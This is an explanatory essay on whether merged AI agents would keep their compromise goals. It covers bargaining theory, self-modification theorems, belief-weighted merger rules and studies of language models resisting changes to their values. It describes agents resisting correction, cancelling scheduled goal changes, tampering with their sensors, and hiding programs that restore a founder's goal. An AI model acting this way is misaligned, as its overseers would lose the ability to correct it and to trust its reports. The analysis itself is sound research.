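# Would the compromise goals of merged AI agents stay fixed?

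## What does it mean for AI agents to merge, and what would have to stay fixed?

In a merger, two or more AI agents with different goals would hand everything they control to one agent, which would then pursue an agreed mix of those goals. People interested in the long-run behaviour of advanced AI have discussed the idea since 2008, chiefly on mailing lists and web forums, as an alternative to trade, treaties and war. No advanced agents have ever merged in this way, so the evidence consists of theorems on bargaining and group choice, small worked examples, and comparisons with human institutions such as companies and constitutions.

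Each agent that enters a merger (a founder) gives up its separate existence because it expects the new agent to pursue a certain mix of the founders' goals, perhaps for a very long time. If the mix later shifted towards the other founder's goal, the exchange might turn out to have been a bad one. A founder would therefore want to know whether the mix will last, which depends on what the mix is. In the standard proposal, it is a weighted sum of the founders' utility functions, called the compromise utility function.

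### A compromise in numbers

Suppose agent A wants paperclips and agent B wants thumbtacks. They own two ore fields of different quality, and each agent owns half of each field. They can split the ore from either field between the two products in any proportion.

| Field | Yield if all its ore goes to paperclips | Yield if all its ore goes to thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
| North | 6 billion | 2 billion |
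| South | 2 billion | 6 billion |

Five terms from decision theory and bargaining theory describe their situation:

- A *utility function* gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. A's utility function, U1, could simply count paperclips in billions, so that 6 billion paperclips score 6.
- *Expected utility* is the probability-weighted average of those numbers. A coin toss between 8 billion paperclips and none has an expected utility of 4 for A.
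- The *feasible set* contains every combination of utilities that the agents could bring about with what they have. Here it includes (8, 0), where all the ore becomes paperclips, and (6, 6), where North makes paperclips and South makes thumbtacks.
- An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no feasible change would help one side without hurting the other. The outcome (6, 6) passes this test and (4, 4) fails it, since both sides could have 6.
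- The *disagreement point* is what each side gets if they reach no agreement. If A and B each work their own halves alone, that is (4, 4).

Utility functions have a firmer basis than the example suggests. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences over gambles satisfy four consistency conditions acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. The function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

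The economist John Harsanyi extended this to groups in 1955. His theorem has three premises. The members and the group all maximize expected utility. They all assign the same probabilities to events. And the group respects its members in a Pareto sense: if both members are indifferent between two prospects, so is the group, and if one member prefers the first prospect while the other does not mind, the group prefers it too. From these premises it follows that the group's utility function must have the form

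U = w1·U1 + w2·U2

with positive weights w1 and w2, give or take a constant. The reasoning is short. Two prospects that give the members the same pair of utilities leave both members indifferent, so the group must be indifferent as well, and its utility can depend on nothing except that pair. Because the group maximizes expected utility, it must also value a gamble between two pairs at the average of what it assigns to each. A function of two numbers that respects averages in this way is a flat plane, and a flat plane over U1 and U2 is a weighted sum plus a constant. Founders with different beliefs fall outside the theorem, because it needs shared probabilities.

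Harsanyi's result fixes the form of the compromise but not the sizes of the weights. In the ore example, the merged agent makes paperclips in the North as long as 6·w1 is more than 2·w2, and thumbtacks in the South as long as 6·w2 is more than 2·w1. Any ratio of w1 to w2 between 1:3 and 3:1, such as 50-50 or 60-40, therefore leads to the same outcome, (6, 6). Once the ratio passes 3:1, the agent makes paperclips in both fields and B gets nothing.

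A weight also has meaning only relative to the scale of the utility function it multiplies. Suppose A counts its paperclips in hundreds of millions instead of billions. Every value of U1 becomes ten times larger, but A's preferences don't change, and A alone would make the same choices. If the new U1 goes into the sum with equal weights, however, the merged agent behaves as if the weights were 10:1, and the thumbtacks disappear. So "equal weights" has no definite meaning until the founders choose a normalization, a rule for putting the two utility functions on a common scale.

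### Choosing the weights

One way round the scale problem is to choose the outcome first and work back to the weights. The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for this in 1950, which economists call the Nash bargaining solution. Write d1 and d2 for what the two sides get at the disagreement point. The parties then pick the feasible point that maximizes

(U1 − d1) × (U2 − d2)

which is the product of their gains from agreeing. In the ore example the gains at (6, 6) are 2 and 2, with a product of 4. Moving a quarter of the South's ore to paperclips gives (6.5, 4.5), and the product falls to 1.25. If A recounts in hundreds of millions, every product becomes ten times larger and the same point still wins. The founders can then look for weights that would lead a merged agent to that point.

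Sometimes no weights reliably produce the agreed outcome. If A owns three quarters of each field instead of half, the disagreement point becomes (6, 2) and the Nash solution moves to (6⅔, 4), where A gets the whole North and a third of the South. A merged agent would accept this outcome only if its weights were exactly 3:1, and at that ratio it scores every division of the South field the same. With w1 = 3 and w2 = 1, the outcomes (8, 0), (6⅔, 4) and (6, 6) all come to 24, so the agent could settle on any of them, and the smallest extra consideration would push it to one end. The usual fix is for the founders to hold a lottery. With probability one third they build an agent with weights of, say, 4:1, which makes only paperclips, and with probability two thirds they build one with equal weights. The expected result is (6⅔, 4), as agreed, and either agent's weights favor a single outcome. The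 draw and the handover would have to happen in a single step, because the founder that lost the draw would have reason to walk away.

All of this depends on the disagreement point, and the founders can disagree about it in good faith. In *freaky fairness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the user cousin_it worked through a game in which two players can earn 6 dollars together and must divide the money. He used the Shapley value, a rule that for two players gives each what it could get alone plus half of the surplus. What a player "could get alone" can reasonably be defined as either the most it can guarantee when it moves first, or the most its opponent cannot stop it from getting when it moves second. In this game, one player owes the other a tiny sum under the first definition, and the debt is reversed under the second. If the players may randomize, the two definitions agree. Even then,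 who owes whom depends on the exact payoffs of an outcome that neither player needs, because a random mix of the other three outcomes can reproduce it.

Only a penny or so is at stake in that game, but the same ambiguity could matter a great deal to founders who are dividing everything they will ever own.

### Where the idea came from

Two corporations that want to cooperate can trade with each other or merge, and each option has overheads. Dai (2008) applied this to AIs in *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list. Trade has bargaining and enforcement costs, and some deals never happen because one side knows things the other does not. A corporate merger avoids some of those costs but adds agency costs, which come from relying on managers and staff whose interests differ from the owners'. In the ore example, swapping half-fields would also take A and B to (6, 6), so any advantage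 of merging there must come from lower overheads.

Dai argued that AIs could get the benefits of a merger without the agency costs. They would create a third AI to optimize a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer all their information and assets to it. Each would have to check just once, during construction, that the new AI will optimize the agreed function, which he thought much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. He suggested that, if this is right, any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton, one agent without rivals.

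The saving comes entirely from never having to check the merged AI's goal again. A corporation pays auditors and directors every year because its managers can change course. Dai assumes the merged AI's goal will stay as built, so it needs no auditors or directors, but the 2008 message gives no argument for this assumption.

Less than two months later he found a problem with the weighted sum itself. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) imagined one AI that cares only about turning at least 60% of the accessible universe into paperclips, and another that wants at least 60% turned into staples. Each scores 1 for success and 0 for anything less. They cannot both succeed, and both fail if they ruin each other in a war or take half each. A merged agent with a weighted sum would pursue whichever goal had even slightly better odds. The AI with the worse odds would foresee this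 and refuse to merge. Both might accept an agent that gives each goal a chance of about one half, but an expected-utility maximizer never ranks a coin toss between two outcomes above the better of the two. Dai concluded that rational agents might agree to merge only into an "irrational" one, and that the standard definition of rationality was too narrow. The lottery at the founding solves this case, because the coin is tossed before the merged agent exists. It does not obviously solve his second case, in which the two AIs disagree about facts.

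How could two agents that do not trust each other make the single check on which everything depends? Tim Freeman, another early contributor to these discussions, had suggested a way for an AI to prove what code it runs. The AI agrees to let a replacement take its place, both parties monitor the construction of the replacement, and the original then shuts down and hands over its resources. Dai saw that the same technique would serve for a merger if both originals hand over to the same replacement. In the comments under *freaky fairness* he called it secure joint construction and gave the steps:

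1. One AI proposes a joint decision algorithm, the other makes a counter-proposal, and they bargain until they agree.
2. They build a new AI together, and each monitors the work to make sure that the new AI implements what they agreed.
3. Each transfers all its resources to the new AI and shuts down.

When asked for something more rigorous, he offered a toy model. Each player submits a program to a construction service, which builds one machine for each distinct program it receives. Each player may then let the machine built from their program play for them in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The players submit the same program, so they share one machine, which cooperates if both have handed over control and defects otherwise. Neither player can then gain by deviating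 alone. If player B fails to hand over control, a more elaborate program could do exactly what player A would have done alone, so A loses nothing by handing over first.

The model shows that a trustworthy construction process could replace a court. It assumes that the players have already settled their bargain somehow, and it ends at the handover, so it doesn't address whether the compromise goals would stay fixed afterward.

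Most readers outside these forums are likely to have met the idea in the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed*. In his story, humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants thumbtacks, and the two AIs meet. War would waste resources, could leave the winner vulnerable to a third party, and might provoke the loser into wrecking everything. The two superintelligences might also be able to predict who would win. If both put the odds at 60-40, they could rewrite themselves into one superintelligence that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. LessWrong's *Values handshakes*, a reference page named after the forum's term for such deals, quotes the passage at length. Alexander says merging has two advantages over splitting the universe down the middle. Resources better suited to one product can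 all go to that product without any trading, and the merged agent presents a unified front to outsiders.

Alexander's 60-40 refers to shares of the output, which are different from weights on the two goals. Suppose a merged agent has 100 tonnes of uniform ore, a tonne makes as many paperclips as thumbtacks, and the agent simply counts both with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. It will make only paperclips, because each tonne adds more value that way. To get Alexander's mix from a weighted sum, the founders need utility functions with diminishing returns. If each founder values the logarithm of its product, the agent puts 60 tonnes into paperclips and 40 into thumbtacks, where one more tonne would add equally on either side (0.6/60 = 0.4/40). But this only works if the founders really value the logarithm. An AI that cares about the plain number of paperclips would be giving up its own goal if it adopted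 the logarithm to get a 60-40 split.

Dai returned to the subject in 2019 in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, where he treated merger as one likely way for AIs to coordinate easily. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that robots would keep human property safe if they used the same laws among themselves as with people. Dai thought work in that direction would likely be futile, because AIs that can combine their utility functions would need no laws among themselves. He also argued that a corrigible AI, which allows a human to shut it down or change how it functions, seemingly could not merge with one that is not corrigible in the same way. If a merged agent lets outsiders alter its goals, the agents that formed it cannot be sure that the mix of goals will stay fixed, whatever weights they agreed on.

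### Three designs

"Merging" covers at least three designs, and the compromise is vulnerable at different points in each. The simplest is Dai's original proposal, in which A and B hand over to a single new agent with one utility function. No part of that agent represents A or B separately.

In the same 2008 message, Dai described an alternative in which the agents stay separate and each rewrites itself to maximize the shared function. He thought this would work just as well if the parties could verify and enforce the agreement, perhaps through a trusted third party, but he noted that the last two groups left in the world would have no third party. Even if two agents run the same algorithm and can be regarded as a single distributed machine, they are still two machines with their own resources, and a later change in one might not reach the other.

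The remaining design keeps factions within the merged agent. Each faction still represents one founder's goals and has some influence of its own, for instance through votes or bids for control of particular decisions. The founders then need not foresee every situation when they set the weights, but the factions can still dispute the compromise.

### Four things that could stay fixed

Suppose again that A and B each have half of both fields, and that they merge with equal weights and get (6, 6). Years later, the merged agent finds a way to make 8 billion paperclips from the South's ore instead of 2 billion. The South can still make only 6 billion thumbtacks, so the agent switches it to paperclips, and the result is (14, 0). B's total falls from 6 to 0, when it would have had 4 without the merger. The weights have not changed, so whether the compromise stayed fixed depends on whether that means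 the weights or the outcome.

In one sense the compromise goal stayed fixed, because its formula still multiplies the same U1 and U2 by the same w1 and w2. The formula could change in two ways. The founding agreement might prescribe the change, for example by tying the weights to some future event, which would make it a planned weight change. A change that the agreement did not prescribe is drift. Founders who fear drift might be content with a planned change, since they took it into account when they made the agreement.

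The merging agents may well not have accounted for a change in what the terms mean. U1 counts paperclips, and somebody or something has to decide what a paperclip is. An agent that comes to describe the world as fields and particles will find no item called "paperclip" in its new description, so it will have to translate the term. Different translations reward different things, though the formula stays exactly the same.

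B's complaint in the example is about its share, the part of the output that serves its goal. Shares depend on technology and resources as well as weights, and a pure weighted sum of paperclip and thumbtack counts does not guarantee either founder a share. A founder that wants a guarantee has to bargain for it explicitly, with a minimum quantity of thumbtacks or a utility function with strong diminishing returns. B may still have been right to sign, because the new process could as easily have favoured thumbtacks, and a founder that cares only about the expected number might knowingly accept the gamble.

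Finally, the founders could fix a procedure and let the weights and shares change, perhaps many times, while the agreement remained in force. They might agree that the merged agent recomputes the Nash solution every thousand years, or that two factions vote on any case the founders did not foresee. In a merger with factions, the procedure may be the only thing the founders settle.

Whether the compromise would last depends on which of these is meant, and the answers can be opposite. The more faithfully the merged agent follows its formula, the more certain it is to stop making B's thumbtacks on the day the new process arrives.

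## Would a merged agent want to keep its compromise goals?

An agent advanced enough to merge could presumably also rewrite its own code, including the part that holds its goals. Dai's 2008 message gave no reason why a merged agent would leave that part alone. The same year, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost any capable goal-seeking system will protect its goals from change unless its design counteracts the tendency. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this tendency goal-content integrity in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Both were writing about ordinary single agents, but a merged agent of the simplest design is also a single agent, with the compromise utility function as its goal.

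### The argument in steps

1. A change of goals affects everything the agent does afterwards.
2. An agent that sees the change coming can predict what its future self would do, which is whatever scores best by the new goals.
3. The agent has to decide now whether to allow the change, and it can only judge by the goals it has now.
4. By those goals, a future self that pursues something else will usually do worse than one that still pursues them. The agent therefore refuses the change, and it takes precautions against accidents and tampering.

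The merged agent with 100 tonnes of uniform ore, whose founders each value the logarithm of their own product, gives paperclips a weight of 0.6 and thumbtacks 0.4. Suppose someone offers to change these weights before it has used any ore. The agent works out what it would make after each change and scores the result by its present formula, 0.6 × ln(paperclip tonnes) + 0.4 × ln(thumbtack tonnes).

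| Weights after the change | Tonnes for paperclips and thumbtacks | A's utility | B's utility | Score by the 60-40 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60-40 (no change) | 60 and 40 | 4.09 | 3.69 | 3.932 |
| 50-50 | 50 and 50 | 3.91 | 3.91 | 3.912 |
| 100-0 | 100 and 0 | 4.61 | minus infinity | minus infinity |

B would have welcomed 50-50 and A would have welcomed 100-0, but the merged agent turns down both. At 100-0 it would make no thumbtacks, and no number of paperclips could make up for that, because the logarithm falls without limit as a quantity approaches zero. The loss at 50-50 is much smaller. A 60-40 agent with only 98 tonnes would score about 3.912, the same as at 50-50, so the agent would give up as much as 2 tonnes of ore to keep its weights.

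The amount the agent would give up to prevent a change drops quickly as the change gets smaller. It would give up only about 20 kilograms to prevent a slip from 60-40 to 59-41. If checking its goals uses more than that, it will let the slip happen. Many slips could add up, and errors in copying the goals to successors are one likely source.

In the example with two ore fields, the agent might not object to a change of weights. Every ratio of weights between 1:3 and 3:1 leads to (6, 6), so a 60-40 agent would score a 50-50 future self the same as itself. The weights would matter if it later found a third field that could yield either 5 billion paperclips or 6 billion thumbtacks. A 60-40 agent would make paperclips there (0.6 × 5 = 3, against 0.4 × 6 = 2.4), while a 50-50 agent would make thumbtacks. So the agent has a reason to guard its weights only if changing them might affect what it produces.

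Bostrom's argument covers only final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. He expects an agent to revise its subgoals whenever it learns something. When the new process arrived in the South field and the merged agent stopped making thumbtacks there, it changed a subgoal and kept its final goal, so the argument doesn't help B in that case.

### A formal version

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into theorems. In their model, an agent does something in the world at each time step, chooses the utility function it will have at the next step, and then receives an observation. It can choose any function at any time. That overstates what a real agent could do, but an agent that declines harmful changes when it could make any of them will also decline them when it has fewer options. The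 agent adds up its expected utility over all future steps and gives later steps less weight. Its behaviour depends on how it does this sum:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that point. Its best move is to adopt a function that gives everything the top score. A merged agent of this kind would drop both paperclips and thumbtacks as soon as it found out how.
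- An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present function, but it predicts its own actions as if it could never change. Since it sees no difference between modifying itself and staying as it is, it may wreck its goals by accident.
- A *realistic* agent scores the future by its present function and also predicts that a modified self would act differently. Everitt and colleagues proved that every later version of such an agent still acts optimally by the original function.

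The proof for the realistic agent works one step at a time. Suppose the agent considers becoming a version that, after some observation the agent thinks possible, would act worse as judged by the original function. That change would give it a lower expected total than staying as it is, so it chooses something else. The version it chooses must therefore act as well as the original would have, and the same reasoning applies to that version's next choice.

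The theorem still allows changes that never matter. The agent could move from 60-40 to 50-50 without violating the theorem if the two ore fields were all it could ever own, but not if it thought it might find the third field.

The result assumes that the agent knows how each modification would change its later behaviour, that nobody else can alter its goals, and that it has one set of beliefs and one discount rate, although the founders of a merger may have differed on both. The theorem also does not rule out an agent tampering with its own observations. If U1 counted the paperclips that the agent's sensors report, the agent could leave U1 untouched and feed the sensors false data.

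Everitt and colleagues also point out that a realistic agent resists correction, so if the founders wrote U2 down wrongly, the merged agent would defend the mistake. It would also try to escape any scheme that replaces its utility function as it learns. Planned weight changes could fail for the same reason. Suppose the founders agree on 60-40 for the first thousand years and 40-60 afterwards, and schedule a replacement of the utility function to make the change. Until then, the merged agent would judge the replacement by the 60-40 formula and have a reason to cancel it. The founders could avoid this by writing a single utility function that weights paperclips at 0.6 in the early period and 0.4 in the later one. The agent would then protect the switch along with the rest of its goal.

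By this analysis, Dai's single check during construction must also cover how the new agent decides whether to modify itself, because a hedonistic agent could start with the right weights and abandon them soon afterwards.

### When an agent would change its goals

Agents usually resist changes to their goals, but the founders gave up agents with pure goals for one with mixed goals. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) described when this makes sense. A chess robot would resist being made to care about checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. But a very poor system might accept payment to take on the goal of promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated one would rather keep some of its goals than be destroyed. A founder that merges to avoid a ruinous war is in a similar position, because merging serves its old goal better than fighting would.

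An agent in this position could try to keep its old goals and merely behave as if it had new ones. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that this may not be enough, because if other agents can at least partly observe its utility function, they may treat it better only after a real change. Bostrom lists two similar social reasons for an agent to change its goals. It might adopt the goal of honouring its commitments so that others will make deals with it, and others might care about its goals for reasons of their own.

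These social reasons disappear if the merger leaves no other agents strong enough to matter. If powerful agents remain, the compromise could come under the same pressure that created it.

In an example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer both adopt a goal that weights the two products 50-50. They then meet a more powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. War would leave 10 billion of each product, while surrender would lead to 30 billion thumbtacks and no paperclips. Under the 50-50 goal, war scores 10 and surrender scores 15, so they surrender. The former paperclip maximizer agreed to both changes because each looked good by the goals it had at the time, yet it ends up with a goal that opposes paperclips.

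As a remedy, Miller and colleagues suggest that the paperclip maximizer should have joined only on condition that its new utility function forbade any further change that would be bad by its original goal. In a merger, both founders would probably want this protection, so the agent could change its goals only when the change would be good by both U1 and U2. But in the example, the condition would commit the merged agent to a war that leaves the thumbtack maximizer with 10 billion thumbtacks instead of 30 billion. Founders would have to decide in advance whether they prefer a compromise that can change under threat or one that may lead to war.

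Miller and colleagues also consider a much harsher environment, in which many agents with equal technology compete for scarce resources, falling slightly behind is fatal, and the agents fail to coordinate. They argue that each survivor would give up nearly all of its original goals in favour of whatever goals best influence its neighbours. They support this with only a short sketch of a game, so it is better read as a possibility than a forecast.

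Goal preservation can also protect the compromise from its founders. Founder A might hide a program in the merged agent that later restores the pure paperclip goal. Miller and colleagues expect agents that have changed their goals to spend resources looking for such traps. The merged agent would judge a return to 100-0 by its 60-40 formula and see it as a disaster, so it would search for A's program as eagerly as B would have.

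Bostrom's other two exceptions seem less likely to trouble a merged agent. One applies to agents with preferences about their own goals, such as wanting to become motivated by compassion. A goal of only making paperclips and thumbtacks includes no such preference, but founders with unsettled values could bring one into the merger. Founders could also add one deliberately by penalizing every change of weights. The agent would then refuse even a harmless move from 60-40 to 50-50, but it would also lose some freedom to bargain with outsiders.

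The remaining exception is storage. If storing part of a utility function takes more resources than that part is ever likely to be worth, the agent has a reason to delete it. Two product counts take up almost no space, but goals as complicated as human values might take up a lot, especially if the agent had to store them in many small machines. It would first delete the clauses that cover very unlikely situations. Because it would give B's losses a weight of only 0.4, it would delete some clauses that B itself would have kept.

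Designers might also remove an agent's incentive to preserve its goals. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a method for converting any reward function into one that gives the agent no reason to avoid updates sent through designated channels. The method works only if the original goal does not include self-preservation as an end in itself. Founders who expected to find mistakes in the compromise could use such a channel to correct them, but whoever controlled the channel could also rewrite the compromise.

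### Where the argument does not apply

The argument applies only to an agent with a definite utility function over outcomes. Dai's "irrational" merged agent, which tosses a coin to choose between its founders' goals, has no such function before the toss, so the argument gives no reason to expect it to keep its rule. Omohundro (2009) argued in *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of his 2008 talk, that a self-improving system would look for irrationalities in itself and remove them, since other agents could exploit them. He added that irrationality in a collective agent often comes from a conflict between parts that are each rational. A coin-tossing merged agent that removed its irrationality might replace its rule with a weighted sum that its founders had never agreed to. Once it had tossed the coin, though, the agent would have one definite goal and a reason to keep it.

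The argument also does not settle what counts as a paperclip once the agent describes the world in new terms. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that an agent might rewrite its goals to carry them over into a new ontology.

Factions cause a more basic problem because each one judges proposals by its own founder's goal. The A faction prefers 100-0 to 60-40 (see A's column in the table), and the B faction prefers 50-50. Each faction will protect its founder's original goal from change, which works against the compromise. Neither faction wants 60-40 for its own sake, so the split lasts only as long as neither has the power to change it.

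### Do present language models resist changes to their goals?

*Utility Engineering* (2025) tested whether language models prefer to keep their current preferences. It estimated the models' preferences between outcomes, then described futures in which some of those preferences had flipped and measured how much the models valued those futures. Larger models were more opposed to large reversals. According to the study, this does not mean that present models actively resist attempts to change their values.

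Whether a model resists a change may depend on what it has learned to identify as itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five open-weight models on statements about what the word "I" refers to, such as the model's weights, its running process or its goal. The training data expressed no wishes or value judgments. Models trained to identify with their goal rejected a proposal to replace it 8 percentage points more often than the untrained models did, and models trained to identify with their preferences rejected new preferences 24 percentage points more often. The models trained to identify with a goal also approved their own shutdown in 95% of decisions when an identical copy would take over the work, compared with 47% for the untrained models. This fits Bostrom's suggestion that for software, keeping the goal may matter more than keeping the particular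 machine, though the models were only answering hypothetical questions.

Two other studies let models edit themselves. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) had six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Over 54 runs, the stated values repeatedly included honesty, clarity and curiosity, even in a run with about 100 rewrites. However, the prompts started empty and the underlying trained models never changed, so each model may simply have written down similar values each time. Stroganov also measured the text of the prompts, not how the models behaved.

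In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), coding agents started with different written values, such as openness or conservation, and some could revise them every round. When agents could revise their values, the performance gap between the best and worst sets shrank about threefold. This suggests that the agents did not keep their original values, though the gap measures how well they coded, not how much their values changed.

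These findings provide little evidence about a merged agent. Present models acquire their tendencies in training, and they have no explicit utility function, so a theorem like Everitt's doesn't apply to them. An editable prompt holds only a small part of what drives a model, so rewriting it changes much less than replacing a final goal would. A closer test would give a model a weighted mix of two parties' goals and then offer to change the weights, but none of the four studies did this.

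## Should the weights stay the same when the founders disagree about facts or about time?

Harsanyi's theorem gives a compromise fixed weights, but only if the founders assign the same probabilities to events. Two AIs with different designers and training might disagree about some facts even after sharing all their evidence. They might also differ in patience, with one caring much less than the other about results that come late. In both cases, constant weights can leave the founders with a deal that both would prefer to replace.

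### A bet about a cake

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes two people, Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. It can give either of them the whole cake or cut it in half. A whole cake is worth 30 to whoever gets it, half is worth 20, and none is worth 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

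If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and Bob, going by his own beliefs, also expects 27. This policy is in effect a bet on the cake's color, with the cake as the stake, and before they see the cake, both prefer it to an even split.

A robot with fixed weights can't carry out the bet. If Alice has weight r and Bob has 1 − r, then once the robot has seen the cake it scores its options like this:

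- all of it to Alice: 30r
- half each: 20
- all of it to Bob: 30(1 − r)

These scores don't depend on the cake's colour. If r is above 2/3, Alice gets the whole cake. If r is below 1/3, Bob gets it, and in between they get half each. The colour can matter only at the two ties. When r is exactly 2/3, giving Alice everything scores the same as cutting the cake, so the robot could let the colour decide between those two options, but then Bob never gets more than half. Likewise, when r is exactly 1/3, Alice never gets more than half. So no fixed weight gives both of them an expected 27.

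Weights that change with the cake's colour do produce the bet. They can both start at 0.5, and when the robot sees the cake, it multiplies each founder's weight by the probability that founder had given to that colour. If the cake is red, the weights become 0.45 for Alice and 0.05 for Bob, or 90% and 10% after rescaling. The three options then score 27, 20 and 3, so Alice gets the cake. If it is green, the weights are reversed and Bob gets it. Any starting weight for Alice between 2/11 and 9/11 leads to the same bet.

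### The general rule

Critch and Russell proved that every Pareto-optimal policy works this way, where a policy is a complete plan for what the agent does after each possible series of observations. For any such policy there are starting weights w1 and w2 for which the agent always takes the action that maximizes

w1 · P1 · E1 + w2 · P2 · E2

P1 is the probability founder 1's original beliefs assigned to the agent's observations so far, given the agent's actions. E1 is the utility founder 1 would expect from the action after updating those beliefs on the same observations. P2 and E2 are the same quantities for founder 2.

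The proof turns two founders into one imaginary agent:

1. Before the agent has observed anything, each policy offers the founders a pair of expected utilities, and each founder works out its number from its own beliefs. The agent may also toss a coin at the start to choose between policies, so the set of available pairs has no dents in its edge. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximizes some weighted sum of the two numbers.
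2. A single agent would maximize the same sum if it thought that a coin had picked one of two worlds for it to live in. With probability w1 it lives in the world as founder 1 imagines it and has the goal U1. With probability w2 it lives in founder 2's world and has the goal U2.
3. An agent in that position would follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Every observation makes it more confident in the world where that observation was more likely. Its odds between the two worlds become w1·P1 to w2·P2, and these are the weights in the formula.

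In the proof w1 is a probability, but in use it is the priority that founder 1 gets, so the merged agent doesn't have to believe there is a coin. Critch and Russell describe the similarity to Bayesian updating as a matter of algebra. If the founders have the same beliefs, P1 always equals P2, so both weights shrink by the same factor and their ratio stays the same, which makes Harsanyi's fixed weights a special case.

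Small disagreements can add up to large changes. In the example with two ore fields, the merged agent makes both products until the ratio of the weights passes 3:1. Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and before using any ore the agent observes a long run of similar events that have nothing to do with ore. For each one, A thinks there is a 60% chance that it will happen and B thinks 50%. When an event happens, A's weight relative to B's grows by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and when one fails to happen it shrinks by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If A is right, 55 trials should bring about 33 events and 22 failures, and

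1.2³³ × 0.8²² ≈ 3.03

so the agent turns both fields over to paperclips and B gets nothing. B had no reason to object at the founding, because if B were right, the weights would have moved towards B at about the same speed. Over a long enough run, each founder was nearly certain of ending up with 8 billion of its product instead of 6 billion.

Only predictions about what the agent observes can change the weights. A disagreement about the far side of a galaxy that the agent never looks at leaves the weights unchanged, no matter how wrong one founder is.

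The rule also requires the founders to report their beliefs honestly, because Bob could gain by hiding how sure he is. If he claims to find red and green equally likely, a red cake moves the weights only to about 64-36, and the robot cuts it in half, while a green cake still goes entirely to Bob. By his real beliefs he would then expect 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 29, instead of the 27 he would expect if he were honest, and Alice would expect only 18. Critch and Russell avoid the problem by assuming that the founders know each other's beliefs at the start and still don't want to revise their own. Founders of a real merger would have to verify beliefs as well as goals, which makes the single check at construction much harder than Dai supposed.

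In other respects the theorem fits a merger better than the cases it was written for. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of the work, considers two nations that might share one powerful AI instead of racing to build two, or a couple who buy a household robot. The nations or the couple still exist after the machine starts work and may try to take back control, which the model leaves out. This omission matters less in a full merger, where the founders have handed everything over.

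### Averaging the beliefs instead

In 2008, Dai suggested a simpler approach in a note at the end of his first message on mergers. The new AI would maximize expected utility using a weighted mix of the founders' beliefs and a weighted mix of their utility functions, so it would have one set of beliefs and one goal, like any ordinary agent. With equal weights, the cake robot would think red and green equally likely and care equally about Alice and Bob. It would cut the cake in half, and each of them would get 20 when they could have expected 27.

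Dai himself found a worse case within two months. Two AIs find an alien safe, and each attempt to open it costs a dollar. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure it knows the combination, but they believe in different combinations. Alone, each would try its own, with an expected value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A merged AI with averaged beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, which makes an attempt worth 1.35, so it would leave the safe shut. Both AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

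Averaging goes wrong because each founder's goal is evaluated partly with the other founder's beliefs, whereas Critch and Russell's formula uses only the beliefs of the founder that holds the goal. If the two AIs want the contents of the safe for different purposes, a merged agent that followed the formula would try both combinations and use the contents for the founder whose guess opened the lock. Each founder would expect 2.7, the same as it would alone, so the safe would no longer be a reason to refuse to merge.

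Dai's conclusion that the standard notion of rationality is too narrow for merged agents looks too strong, at least for disagreements about facts. Step 2 of the proof shows that the merged agent acts exactly like an ordinary expected-utility maximizer facing an unusual problem. We can even write the rule with fixed weights. In this version, the robot treats red and green as equally likely, but multiplies Alice's utilities by 1.8 if the cake is red and by 0.2 if it is green, and does the reverse for Bob. A 50-50 sum of these adjusted utilities gives the options for a red cake the same scores as before, 27, 20 and 3.

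The founders would do better to write the rule this second way, for the same reason that a scheduled change of weights has to be part of the goal itself. Before it sees the cake, a robot with averaged beliefs, plain 50-50 weights and an instruction to replace those weights afterward would value an even split at 20 and the bet at 15, so it would have a reason to delete the instruction. A robot with the adjusted functions would instead protect the bet.

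### Would a selfish founder accept the bet?

The AI researcher Abram Demski, in *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!*, noticed that the weights move like the bankrolls of gamblers who follow the Kelly criterion. This is a formula for how much of one's money to stake on a favourable bet. For a bet that multiplies the stake by r if it wins, which happens with probability p, the fraction to stake is

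f = (p·r − 1) / (r − 1)

The result is the same if each founder bets their whole bankroll, split across the outcomes in proportion to how likely they think each one is. Suppose Alice and Bob have 50 chips each. Alice puts 45 on red and 5 on green, and Bob does the opposite. They divide the pot in proportion to what each bet on the correct colour. If the cake is red, they split the 100 chips 45 to 5, so Alice gets 90 and Bob gets 10, the same as their weights after a red cake.

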